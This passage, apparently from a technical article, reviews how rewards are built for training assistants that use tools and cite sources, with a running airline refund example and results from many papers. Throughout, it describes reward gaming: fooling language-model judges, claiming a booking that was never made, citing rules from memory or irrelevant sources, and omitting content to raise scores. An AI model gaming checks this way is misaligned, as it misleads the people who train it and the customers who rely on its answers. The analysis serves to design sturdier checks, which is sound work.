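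But the method would reject the assistant that adds the bag in a second call, because the reference contains only a booking call. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier assumes there is only one right set of write actions. If the reference sends a message through one messaging app and the assistant uses the other, the attempt fails. They argue that the approach gives more control because it effectively compares the states after every change instead of only at the end. They also found that a list of actions is easier for people to write and read than a list of differences between two states.

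They tested the verifier on 450 attempts that people had labelled as right or wrong:

| | Agreement with the labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gaia2 verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of accepted attempts that were correct, and recall is the share of correct attempts that the checker accepted. When the judge was used alone, nearly half the attempts it accepted were wrong. The verifier also uses a judge, but for much narrower questions, such as whether two emails mean the same thing, after exact checks have handled the rest. The judge is still a weak point in training, because a model can learn to write text that the judge wrongly accepts. Froger and colleagues added checks against this.

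### Why the airline and the customer are simulated

Whichever check a developer uses, calls made during training normally go to a simulated booking system. On a real system, four attempts at the Denver booking could charge the customer's card four times, and at least one of the flights might stop in Chicago. Training can't avoid such mistakes, because the model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts.

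GRPO also needs every attempt in a group to start from the same state. If the first attempt takes the last seat on HX480, the second attempt has a different task, and comparing their rewards doesn't show which behaviour was better. To prevent this, a program can reset a simulated airline before each attempt.

In *From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models for all three domains of τ²-bench and got their best airline results with large batches of 512 conversations each. They note that an agent that is better at using tools could carry out unauthorized actions, so they kept training and testing inside restricted benchmark environments.

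No developer can hire people for this many conversations, so a language model plays the customer. Barres, Dong and colleagues found that these simulated customers made errors in 40% of conversations in the retail domain and critical errors in 12%. In the telecom domain, the rates were 16% and 6%. They credit the lower rates to the telecom customers' tools, which operate a simulated phone whose state limits what the customers can do and report.

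A mistake by the customer model can make a correct assistant fail. If the customer model doesn't mention the bag, the assistant books HX480 without one, the database differs from the expected one, and the reward is 0. If the customer model mentioned the bag in another conversation in the same group, training then pushes the assistant away from reasonable behaviour.

Gao, Chen and colleagues measured how a simulated customer's mistakes affect an assistant's training. In their telecom tasks, an open model playing the customer sometimes ignored the assistant's instructions and tried irrelevant tools on its phone until the task failed. They fine-tuned the customer model on synthetic conversations, then trained the same assistant with each version. The assistant scored 85.4% on the telecom tasks before this training, 75.6% after training with the original customer, and 95.6% after training with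 the fine-tuned customer.

This is strong evidence that a bad simulated customer can ruin training even when the checker compares the states correctly. But it comes from the domain where the customer has the most to do. Airline customers in τ²-bench have no tools and only talk, so the effect may be smaller there.

### Generating tasks together with their checks

Training also needs many more tasks than the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Gao, Chen and colleagues used language models to write more tasks. One model draws up plans for different kinds of task, each with criteria for judging the results. A second model follows a plan to write a task with an instruction for the customer and the expected outcome. A third checks the task, and two more act out the conversation between customer and assistant.

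Another model then labels the conversation a success or a failure. If it failed, the model also labels the cause as either the assistant's mistake or a faulty task. The system uses these labels to revise the plan and the criteria before writing more tasks. For instance, if tasks keep failing because their instructions are vague, the system changes the plan to require more precise instructions.

Each task comes with a small program that checks the result during reinforcement learning. The program gives a reward of 1 if the final state fully matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. This comparison may be looser than τ-bench's, since Gao, Chen and colleagues describe it as covering the "key entities and actions" and not the whole database.

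They first fine-tuned their models on the successful conversations and then applied reinforcement learning. These are their results on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, in per cent:

| Model | Stage | Single attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | before training | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| | after fine-tuning | 60.0 | 38.0 |
| | after reinforcement learning | 70.5 | 52.0 |
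| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | before training | 58.0 | 32.0 |
| | after fine-tuning | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| | after reinforcement learning | 73.0 | 64.0 |

The last column gives the share of tasks that the model solved in all four attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced this measure because an airline needs an assistant that works every time. If the smaller trained model had a 70.5% chance of solving each task, it would solve only about 25% of them four times in a row. It solved 52%, so it must solve some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

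The larger model's 73.0% equals the score that Gao, Chen and colleagues list for Gemini 3.0 Pro. On the telecom tasks it reached 98.3%, slightly above the best competitor, but on the retail tasks it reached only 75.0%, well below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 86.2%. These comparisons need some care because the researchers trained a separate model for each domain, on synthetic tasks from that domain, and took the competitors' scores from a public leaderboard. There are also only 50 airline tasks, so each task is worth two percentage points.

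Two other choices lowered the airline score. With 256 conversations in a batch instead of 512, the smaller model reached only 64% to 66%. It reached 65.0% when the researchers kept groups in which all attempts had the same reward. They attribute the second drop to noise, but such groups have advantages of zero, so they may just have taken up batch space that more useful groups could have filled.

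Checking and revising the tasks improved the data. An older 30-billion-parameter model scored 38.0% on the airline tasks before training and 56.0% after fine-tuning on the full system's conversations. It scored 50.0% when the data was made without the models that check tasks and conversations, and 44.0% when it was made without revising plans. Fine-tuning on conversations from a process that human experts designed and refined by hand gave 52.0%. These results are for fine-tuning, where the model imitates recorded conversations. They don't measure how often a generated checker is wrong, which matters more once its verdict becomes the reward.

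### Inferring the state without a database

Generated tasks still need a working airline system with a database and tools, which can take a lot of work to build. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal (2026) give the example of AppWorld, a simulated world of apps that took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. They replaced the database with a language model's account of what it would contain, which they call a proxy state.

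For each task, the author writes down the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the system's initial and expected final states, and the assistant's expected behaviour. One language model plays the customer, and others simulate the tools. After every tool call, a model called the state tracker reads the whole history and writes out the current state. It changes the state only if the call was meant to change something and the tool's result indicates success. The simulated tools read this state before they answer the next call.

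In the Denver example, the state would start with no bookings for customer C-3071. After a successful call to `book_flight`, the tracker would add HX480 on 14 November with one bag. A judge then compares the final state and the assistant's messages with the expected ones. It returns one of three verdicts: the assistant reached the goal, it failed through its own error, or it failed because of the customer. In training, a developer can discard attempts that get the third verdict instead of penalizing the assistant for them.

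The method's reliability depends on the models that simulate the tools and customers. With careful task descriptions, the simulated tools invented information in 1.33% of conversations and the simulated customers in 0.67%, according to a second judge, also a language model. When Chuang and colleagues used a weaker model as the state tracker, the rate for tools rose to 3.61%. Both rates also rose steadily as they removed facts from the task descriptions, because the models invented details to fill the gaps. People who checked 50 of the tracker's updates judged 92% of them correct.

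The evidence for the judge is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, human experts and the judge agree in more than 90% of cases. In the test described in the appendix, two experts and the judge labelled 50 conversations. All three agreed on 94.7% of the labels for invented information but only 82.7% of those for reaching the goal. The average over the three kinds of label is 90.7%, which may be the source of the abstract's claim. For a reward, the relevant figure is 82.7%. It is a strict measure, since it also counts as disagreement any case in which the two experts disagreed with each other. The figure is also somewhat puzzling, because no whole number of conversations out of 50 gives 82.7%.

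Changing the models behind the simulation altered the scores considerably. GPT-5 reached the goal in 85.76% of attempts in the original setup, but in 75.78% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge and a different model ran the simulation. The five assistants kept the same order in every setup, which is reassuring for a benchmark meant to rank models. But in training, the reward depends on the verdict for each attempt, and a ten-point drop means many verdicts could change with the choice of models.

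Chuang and colleagues used their verdicts to select successful conversations for fine-tuning, not as rewards in reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on its own successes raised its score only from 65.64% to 67.11%, while fine-tuning it on GPT-5's raised it to 77.34%. These results don't show whether a proxy state would be reliable as a reward. The fake booking would be a good test, because the tracker reads the assistant's messages along with the tool calls and must not take "your flight is booked" as evidence of a booking.

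### Replacing the state with a checklist

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, used a language model's verdicts as rewards and did not check a final state at all. They started from recorded conversations between customers and assistants, which a language model had written. GPT-5 turned each of the assistant's turns into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, for about 10 cents per conversation. Each question has a weight, a description of what counts as passing, and a pointer to the passage in the recording that it came from. During training, a smaller model answers the questions for each new attempt.

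A checklist for the Denver booking might look like this:

- Did the assistant book HX480 for 14 November with one bag? (weight 0.5)
- Did it say that a full refund is available only within 24 hours of booking? (0.3)
- Did it cite rule 7.2? (0.2)

The reward for a turn is the sum of the weights of the questions that the judge answers with "yes", and the reward for the conversation is the average over its turns. Zhang, Song and colleagues prefer such questions to an overall score because a judge answers them more consistently, and GRPO can magnify small random differences between scores. The second question would also catch the false promise of a refund at any time, if the judge reads carefully. But because this method adds the weights, whereas τ-bench multiplies its two conditions, an assistant that answers the refund question perfectly and fakes the booking gets 0.5 here and 0 in τ-bench.

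The customer's messages come straight from the recording, so she can't make new mistakes or answer unexpected questions. Some questions on the checklist are therefore compulsory. If the assistant fails one, the conversation stops, because the customer's next recorded message might no longer make sense.

If the assistant calls a tool exactly as in the recording, it gets the recorded result. Otherwise, a language model makes up a plausible one. This let the researchers train with more than 5,000 tools without programming any of them, but no database keeps the made-up results consistent with one another.

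An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 26.8% on τ²-bench, compared with 18.4% for the same model after fine-tuning on the same conversations. On the airline tasks alone, the gain was smaller, from 23.5% to 27.0%. The researchers' two open comparison models, one of which was also the judge, both averaged about 32%. Zhang, Song and colleagues attribute the gap to conversation length, since they trained with at most 30 turns and τ²-bench can require up to 200.

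They then trained a stronger 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 synthetic tasks that used the same tools as the benchmark's airline and retail domains. It averaged 41.4%, against 32.8% with fine-tuning alone. Its telecom score rose from 23.7% to 37.0%, although none of the training tasks came from that domain, so some of what it learned also applied outside airline and retail. Its airline score rose only from 30.0% to 33.0%, a gain of fewer than two of the 50 tasks.

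## Checking that the cited text exists

Because comparing databases shows only whether the assistant booked HX480, a separate program checks that the fare rule it cites is real by looking up the rule and searching it for the quoted words. The hard parts are choosing which text to search and deciding what counts as a match. If annotators have marked the right evidence for a task, the program can also measure how closely the citation matches it.

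### Looking up the identifier

Suppose the airline's search tool returns each fare rule with its number, and the checker records the numbers returned in each rollout. The checker should look up the cited rule in this record, not in the airline's whole rule book. After many refund questions in training, the model may learn that the answer is usually rule 7.2 and cite it without searching. That citation would pass a check against the whole rule book, and training would reinforce a habit that fails as soon as the airline rewrites its rules.

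One source can also have several names. The assistant might write "Rule 7.2" or "§ 7.2", and a scientific paper may exist as a preprint and as a published version with a slightly different title. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, had to handle this when they trained a model to restore missing citations. The model reads a passage from a paper with its citation removed, searches the index Semantic Scholar and picks a paper. The reward is 1 if the passage originally cited that paper, and 0 otherwise. To check for a match, the program compares Semantic Scholar's identifiers first and uses normalized titles only as a fallback.

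The model can pick only a paper that it retrieved in the same rollout, so it can't invent one, but it can still pick the wrong one. The 4-billion-parameter model found the paper the author cited for 49.4% of 299 test passages before reinforcement learning and 59.8% afterwards. Any other paper earns a reward of 0, even if it supports the passage equally well. The task is easier than finding citations in general because Choi and colleagues kept only passages for which a query made from the passage itself returns the right paper among the top results.

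The same kind of check works for images. *RegionReasoner* (2026) describes a reward for citing the image regions that a question refers to, with a penalty for made-up coordinates.

### Searching for the quotation

The simplest test of containment is an exact substring search, which asks whether the source contains the quotation character for character. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, applied it to a small model that extracted facts from 300 aviation accident reports and had to copy its evidence from each report. The grounding rate is

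grounding rate = 100 × (quotations found in the report) / (quotations given)

The rate was 54.02% with four fixed examples in the prompt and 59.45% when a program chose the four examples most similar to the report.

Nanyonga and colleagues point out that a quotation may fail this test and still be faithful to the report. Their reference annotations, made by aviation experts, needed transcription and formatting corrections before all 3,775 quotations matched.

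A correct quotation can fail the check. Suppose the airline's fare rule comes from a PDF in which the word "refundable" is split across two lines, so the stored text contains "refund-", a line break and "able". The assistant correctly quotes "only taxes are refundable", but the search doesn't find it, which is a false negative.

The usual remedy is to normalize both texts before the search:

| Difference | Repair | What can go wrong |
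|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces and line breaks | Reduce each run of white space to one space | Words from neighbouring table columns run together |
| Hyphen at a line break | Delete the hyphen and join the parts | "non-refundable" may become "nonrefundable" |
| Curly or straight quotation marks, long or short dashes | Convert each to one form | Very little |
| Special Unicode characters, such as "fi" stored as a single character | Convert them to ordinary letters and digits | "24" followed by a raised footnote number 2 becomes "242" |

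For hyphens, the checker can search twice, with and without the hyphen. It should not delete all punctuation, because that would turn rule 7.2 into rule 72.

A substring search can also match part of a word. The words "refundable after 24 hours" occur inside "non-refundable after 24 hours", so the checker should accept only matches that begin and end at a word boundary and should treat a hyphen as part of the word.

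A quotation with an ellipsis can mislead even when every piece of it appears in the source. A checker that splits the quotation at each ellipsis and looks for the pieces in order would accept "Economy fares are refundable in full … After 24 hours". Both pieces occur in rule 7.2 in that order, but together they reverse its meaning. The safest choice in training is to forbid ellipses and let the model give two separate quotations.

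Some checkers might instead accept a near match, for example if at least 95% of the characters agree. This works badly for rules. Changing "24 hours" to "48 hours" in the first sentence of rule 7.2 alters two of its 64 characters, so the false version still matches at 97%. The hyphen and line break in "refundable" add two characters to a 42-character sentence, which gives a match of about 95%. The false deadline scores higher than the harmless line break, so no threshold can accept the line break and reject the deadline.

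The model could also give character positions instead of a quotation. For example, the second sentence of rule 7.2 runs from position 65 to position 107, counting from zero. The program can then copy out the text, which removes copying errors. But language models process text in tokens and are unreliable at counting characters, and one extra space near the start of the document shifts every later position. An existence check also can't detect a random guess, because any two positions inside the document yield real text. Numbering the sentences and having the model cite those numbers avoids the need to count characters.

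Very short quotations cause false positives. Suppose the assistant tells the customer that she can cancel at any time for a full refund, and quotes "may be cancelled". These words occur in many fare rules, including one about flights that may be cancelled in bad weather and one about seat reservations that may be cancelled online. If the checker searches everything the model retrieved, the quotation passes even though it doesn't identify a particular rule.

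Searching for the quotation in only the cited rule helps, but the assistant can still quote a common phrase such as "may be cancelled" and cite any rule that contains it. A minimum length of, say, eight words would reject that phrase, but it would also reject good short quotations such as "only taxes are refundable". A better test is to require that the quotation occur in only one of the retrieved rules, which rejects "may be cancelled" and still accepts "only taxes are refundable" if no other retrieved rule contains those words.

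### Keeping the text that the model saw

All these tests need the copy of the source that the assistant read. Suppose the assistant reads rule 7.2 on the airline's website, and the checker downloads the page an hour later. If the airline has changed the deadline in the meantime, an accurate quotation will fail the check.

Search snippets cause the opposite error. A search result might show only "Economy fares are refundable in full…" with a link to the page. If the assistant never opens the page but guesses the rest of the sentence correctly, the quotation will match the full page, and training will reinforce the guess.

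The checker should store every tool result exactly as the model received it, after any shortening or conversion, because conversion can remove a good deal of content. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) converted more than 114,000 research papers from PDF to plain text with formatting marks, replacing figures and some formulas with placeholders. A model given such a file doesn't receive everything in the paper.

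Stored results also allow a check to be repeated later. Choi and colleagues record the date of each search and the identifiers it returned, because Semantic Scholar keeps changing. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains models to verify factual claims using a fixed local collection of documents, so the sources are the same for every rollout. The paper lists this as a limitation because real fact-checking involves far larger collections that change constantly.

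### Making invented quotations impossible

An early system, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter GopherCite, prevented false quotations instead of penalizing them (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). The system sent the user's question to Google Search and showed the model text from the results. The model then wrote a claim, a document title and a quotation, separated by fixed symbols. While the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only text that occurred in the named document.

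After a short round of fine-tuning, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without this constraint. Adding the constraint made every quotation pass the containment test, so reinforcement learning could focus on answer quality. Paid raters compared pairs of answers and marked whether each was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. A second model learned to predict their judgements, and its score served as the main reward.

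Raters found 80% of the answers to a set of factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of the answers to questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

The constraint didn't ensure that a quotation showed why the model had made a claim, because the model wrote the claim first and then selected a quotation for it. The system also treated every page that the search returned as reliable. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it could provide real quotations for false answers.

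No single method replaced GopherCite. In the newer systems that Choi and colleagues and He and colleagues describe, the model decides what to search for and cites sources by identifier, and a program computes the reward without human ratings. Verbatim quotation is still used in systems whose answers consist only of quotes, such as the one Recski and colleagues built to answer questions about research papers with passages copied from them. Their 150-million-parameter model for selecting passages scored 53.6 on overlap with the passages that annotators had marked, compared with 48.7 for the best large language model they tested. Such a system can't misquote a paper, but it can still choose an irrelevant passage.

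### Rewarding quotations that occur in the source

Containment can also serve directly as a reward. Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to list the events in a text. Each event has a trigger, which is the word that signals it, and arguments, such as the people and places involved. The model must copy both from the text. The groundedness reward is

R_grd = ½ × (s_trigger + s_arg)

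where s_trigger is the share of the model's triggers that occur in the text, and s_arg is the same share for its arguments. Each share is 0 if the model lists nothing.

If the model gives one real trigger and four arguments, one of them invented, the reward is ½ × (1 + 0.75) = 0.875. If it leaves out the invented argument, the reward rises to 1. The reward stays at 1 even if the model also leaves out two of the three real arguments, because the formula counts only what the model has written.

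Adjali and colleagues started with a reward for accuracy and valid format, which gave an average F1 score (a single number combining precision and recall) of 27.36 on seven data sets. Adding the groundedness reward raised the average to 28.73. The score rose on four data sets, two of which accounted for most of the improvement, and fell on the other three.

The model also became too cautious. It missed 2,422 more arguments than with the original reward, the largest increase of any reward in the comparison. Invented text became rarer, but by a similar amount with every added reward, including those that don't test for containment. With all the rewards combined, including one for covering enough events and arguments, the average reached 30.79 and the model missed 956 more arguments than with the original reward.

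An airline assistant trained only on a containment reward would have the same incentive. It could quote one safe sentence and leave out the one about taxes.

### Measuring overlap with marked evidence

If annotators have marked the right evidence, the checker can penalize both missing and surplus citations. He and colleagues give their model a factual claim and up to three searches. The model answers that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and lists the identifiers of its evidence. With E_pred for this list and E_gold for the annotators' list, the evidence reward is

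R_evidence = |E_pred ∩ E_gold| / |E_pred ∪ E_gold|

The score compares the list of cited evidence with the list of right evidence, dividing the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. If the right evidence is rule 7.2 alone, citing only that rule scores 1. Citing rules 7.2 and 7.3 scores 0.5, and citing ten rules including 7.2 scores 0.1, so the assistant doesn't benefit from citing everything it found.

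A correct verdict earns another 2 points, which He and colleagues multiply by a validity weight. For claims that the evidence supports or refutes, the weight is 1 if the model cites all the marked evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess without evidence earns nothing for the verdict.

The table gives the average evidence score before and after training for two models with 3 billion parameters:

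| Data set | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| EX-FEVER | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| FEVER | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| SciFACT | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| HOVER | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

These gains come from training with the whole reward. In a separate run without the evidence reward, the Qwen model's evidence score rose for about 40 training steps and then declined, which suggests that rewarding verdicts alone doesn't keep citations accurate.

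He and colleagues also report how often the verdict and the evidence are both right. For the Qwen model, this rate rose from 19.00% to 49.11% on FEVER, almost entirely because of gains on claims that the evidence supports or refutes. On EX-FEVER it rose from 17.62% to 31.69%, but about three-fifths of that gain came from claims with insufficient evidence. For those claims, the evaluation doesn't require the model to find every marked item.

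The same ratio works for areas of an image. In *MCite-RL*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about pictures of document pages and to cite its evidence by drawing a box around it. Before answering, the model can crop the page several times to look more closely. The reward for the final box is the area it shares with the annotators' box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. (The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar reward for locating objects in images and moments in videos.) The reward for the last crop divides the shared area by the area of the annotators' box alone, so the model isn't penalized for including extra area around the evidence.

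If the marked paragraph fills a quarter of the page, a crop of the whole page earns 1, but a final citation of the whole page earns only 0.25. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about Wikipedia pages, in per cent, show why both rewards matter:

| Rewards in training | Correct answers | Citation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.00 | 36.05 |
| Without the crop reward | 57.60 | 34.50 |
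| Without the final-citation reward | 54.00 | 13.15 |
| Without either citation reward | 54.20 | 20.56 |
| Without the answer reward | 53.20 | 41.65 |

With the crop reward alone, citations were worse than with no citation reward, because the model learned to make oversized crops. Using the citation rewards together improved the answers too. But citation overlap was highest when the model had no reward for answering correctly, so citing accurately and answering correctly also compete to some extent.

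The quality of an overlap reward depends on the annotators' choices. For one query, the annotators working with Recski and colleagues marked a single 92-character sentence in a section of 4,700 characters, but 76% of the text in another retrieved section. An assistant that quotes both sentences of rule 7.2 would lose reward if the annotator had marked only the second, even though a customer might find the longer quotation more helpful.

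### A real quotation from the wrong rule

Nanyonga and colleagues distinguish traceability from support. Finding a quotation word for word in an accident report shows where the text came from, but not that it justifies the fact the model extracted. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction for images and use a language-model judge to decide whether the cited area supports the answer.

Suppose the customer has an economy ticket, and the search for fare rules also returns rule 7.3, "Business fares are refundable in full at any time." The assistant cites the rule, quotes it exactly and promises her a full refund whenever she likes. The identifier resolves, the quotation is long enough, and it occurs in no other rule, so the citation passes these checks even though the rule doesn't cover her ticket.

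## Checking that the cited text supports the claim

To reject a real quotation from the wrong rule, such as the business-fare rule 7.3 for an economy ticket, a checker has to compare the rule with the claim. Most systems do this in four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Collect the text that each claim cites.
3. Ask a model whether that text supports the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a reward.

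The first step, splitting sentences into claims, matters because a cited passage may support only part of a sentence. For example, "You can get a full refund within 24 hours, and after that only the taxes, which go back to your card" makes three claims, and rule 7.2 supports two of them. A checker that judges the whole sentence must either reject two good claims or accept an unsupported one. Splitting avoids this, but "after that only the taxes" is unclear on its own. The program has to rewrite it as "After 24 hours, only taxes are refundable", and a language model that rewrites a claim can change its meaning.

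For the third step, developers use either an entailment model or a judge. An entailment model only predicts whether one text follows from another. A judge can also give graded verdicts and consider the customer's question, but it may change its verdict when the same claim is reworded.

### Citation recall and precision as rewards

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, were by their own account the first to train a model with separate rewards for the parts of a cited answer. They took their two measures of citation quality from ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations:

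citation recall = (sentences that their cited passages support) / (all sentences)

citation precision = (citations that help to support their sentence) / (all citations)

Rewarding both recall and precision keeps the model from gaming either one. A model rewarded only for recall does best by citing every passage after every sentence, while one rewarded only for precision can cite a single clearly supporting passage once and leave the rest of the answer without sources.

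In training, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model receives a question and five retrieved passages and writes an answer that cites them. To measure citation recall, an entailment model checks whether each sentence follows from its cited passages combined. The sentence earns +0.2 if it does and −0.2 if it doesn't. To measure precision, the entailment model checks whether each cited passage is necessary, and the citation earns +0.2 if it is and −0.2 if it isn't. A third reward gives +0.2 for each expected fact that the answer contains and −0.2 for each one it lacks.

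The direct way to test whether a cited passage is necessary is to remove it and check whether the remaining passages still support the claim. Suppose the assistant promises a full refund within 24 hours and cites rule 7.2 and a rule about seat reservations. The claim is still supported without the seat rule but not without rule 7.2, so recall is 1 and precision is ½. The test goes wrong when two sources say the same thing. If the assistant cites rule 7.2 and a help page that repeats it, both look unnecessary because removing either one leaves the claim supported. A fairer checker also checks whether each source supports the claim by itself, and counts a source as surplus only if it doesn't and the claim is still supported without it.

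Huang and colleagues gave the recall reward at the last token of each sentence, the precision reward at the closing bracket of each citation, and the reward for facts at the end of the answer. They trained with PPO, which is older than GRPO and can use rewards at individual tokens. They also tried rejection sampling, in which the model writes several candidate answers and learns to imitate the highest-scoring ones. Combining the two methods worked best. The table compares this combination to the same training with a single reward per answer, the sum of the separate rewards. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5 contains mostly questions about why or how something happens.

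| Training | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating ChatGPT's cited answers | 74.80 | 67.99 | 49.69 | 45.71 |
| Then one reward per answer | 74.86 | 69.37 | 55.62 | 50.58 |
| Or rewards per sentence and citation | 77.83 | 76.33 | 60.86 | 60.23 |

On a third data set, QAMPARI, where answers are lists, both scores rose by only about a point.

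These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers used the same automatic measures for training and testing. The model may have improved its scores partly by learning what the entailment model accepts. The improvement did carry over to ExpertQA, a data set the model had not trained on, where the share of supported sentences rose from 51.33% to 66.12%. But a separate score for factual accuracy barely changed there, from 83.46 to 83.78.

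Huang and colleagues also removed rewards to see what each contributed, using only rejection sampling. Without the citation rewards, citation recall on ASQA fell from 77.65% to 49.51%. Without the reward for facts, the model found 12.62% of the expected answers on QAMPARI, down from 17.48%, so a support reward alone teaches the model to say less, as a containment reward alone does.

### When the sources don't contain the answer

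Huang and colleagues found that when the search returned nothing useful, their trained model could answer from memory and cite irrelevant passages. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), by Sim, Pala and colleagues, adds a reward for refusing to answer. Their method, Ground-GRPO, still uses an entailment model to check citations, but it trains with GRPO.

A statement that contains an expected answer scores 0.5. A correct citation adds 0.5 and a wrong one subtracts 0.5, so a right answer with a wrong citation scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Statements without an expected answer get no citation reward, so the model gains nothing by adding well-sourced but irrelevant facts.

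To reward refusals, the program scores each response from 0 to 1 on its similarity to a standard apology for not finding an answer. If the documents lack the answer, a response above 0.85 earns its similarity score and any other response earns 0. If the documents contain the answer, refusing earns 0 and attempting an answer earns 0.5, plus whatever the statements earn. Comparing wording is a crude way to detect refusals. If an airline assistant correctly refuses by saying "None of the rules I found covers pets", the program would probably count this as an attempt to answer and give it 0.

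Training has two stages. The model first sees 300 questions that the documents can answer, then 3,000 questions of which half have no answer in the documents. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons before answering, on ExpertQA, in per cent:

| Training | Questions answered | Answer correctness | Refusals | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.63 | 40.29 | 43.67 | 42.72 |
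| First stage only | 99.42 | 36.74 | 25.94 | 50.83 |
| Second stage only | 80.82 | 38.88 | 45.56 | 48.95 |
| Both stages | 52.70 | 39.64 | 60.92 | 57.09 |

The last three columns are F1 scores. After the first stage alone, the model's citations improved, but it almost never refused to answer, as expected when refusing was never correct in that stage. With both stages, it answered about half the questions and had the best scores for refusals and citations. Across three reasoning models and three other data sets, training with both stages beat the second stage alone in seven of nine comparisons. Sim and colleagues attribute this to the reward being noisy when a model learns everything at once. The two-stage models were also trained on 10% more examples, though that seems too few to account for the whole difference.

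Sim and colleagues' overall score, the average of the three F1 scores, can hide a large drop in one of them. They applied Ground-GRPO to a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from GPT-4's answers. On ASQA, its citation score rose from 76.97 to 94.92 and its answer score fell from 63.22 to 47.60, but the average barely changed, from 68.38 to 68.52. The researchers attribute the lower answer score to exact string matching, which penalizes small differences in wording, and to a strict reward that may have taught the model to give only the one or two answers it was sure of. The second explanation depends on how the program combines the rewards for statements. If it adds them, another statement can't lower the total, because the least it can earn is 0. If it averages them, a doubtful statement can lower the reward, so the model has a reason to leave it out.

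### Grading each claim with a judge

Entailment models and lists of expected answers suit short factual questions. But a deep research agent searches many times and writes a long report, which may contain dozens of claims and has no single correct wording. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent of this kind and used a language model to judge its citations.

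The agent wraps each claim in a tag with the identifiers of the snippets it relies on, and the program keeps every snippet in a store. For each claim c, the program joins the cited snippets and asks the judge two questions:

- Support, r(c): does the joined text support the claim fully (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0)?
- Relevance, p(c): is the joined text relevant to the claim (1) or not (0)?

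If a claim has no citation, p(c) is 1 and the judge decides whether the claim needs one. If it does, r(c) is 0. If it doesn't, as with a greeting, r(c) is 1. Shao and colleagues call r recall and p precision, and combine them for each claim as

F1(c) = 2 × r(c) × p(c) / (r(c) + p(c))

or 0 if both are 0. The program also calculates v, the share of distinct cited identifiers that exist in the store, which is 0 if the answer cites nothing. The citation reward is

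R = 0.6 × (average F1 over all claims) + 0.4 × v

Suppose the airline also has a rule 8.1, "We pay refunds to the original card", and the assistant makes three claims:

| Claim | Cites | r | p | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can get a full refund within 24 hours of booking." | rule 7.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "We pay the refund to the card you used, within five days." | rule 8.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Changing your flight is free." | rule 9.4, which doesn't exist | 0 | 0 | 0 |

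The average F1 is 0.556, and two of the three identifiers exist, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.556 + 0.4 × 0.667 = 0.60. Without the third claim, it would be 0.90. If the assistant kept the claim but dropped the invented citation, the reward would be 0.73, because the claim would still score 0 but every remaining identifier would exist. The formula therefore penalizes an invented source more than a missing one. Citing a real but irrelevant source instead would also give 0.73, so the assistant loses nothing by attaching such a source to an unsupported claim.

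The relevance question's only practical effect is to raise the score for partial support from 0.5 to 0.67. A text that supports a claim is relevant to it, so p is 1 whenever r is above 0, unless the judge contradicts itself. When r is 0, F1 is 0 whatever p is. Because the judge sees the snippets joined together, the assistant can cite five irrelevant rules alongside rule 7.2 and still get full marks. Huang and colleagues' precision reward would penalize each of the five. The two papers use "precision" for different tests, which matters when comparing their results.

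The formula also doesn't measure whether the assistant answered the question. The reply "Thank you for your message. Can I help with anything else?" contains no claim that needs a citation, so the average F1 is 1, v is 0 and the reward is 0.60, the same as for the three claims about refunds. For this reason, Shao and colleagues use the citation reward only as a supplement. Their main reward comes from rubrics, which list criteria that a good answer to the particular question should meet, such as "states that only taxes are refundable after 24 hours".

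Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted this citation reward for another 8-billion-parameter agent. They kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but made the second term stricter. It still depends on v, but it also takes into account whether the cited claims are long enough to mean something, how evenly the citations spread through the text, and whether there are at least six distinct valid sources. With Q for v multiplied by the share of cited claims that are long enough, d for the spread and n for the number of valid sources divided by six (at most 1), the second term is

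Q × (0.7 + 0.1 × d + 0.2 × n)

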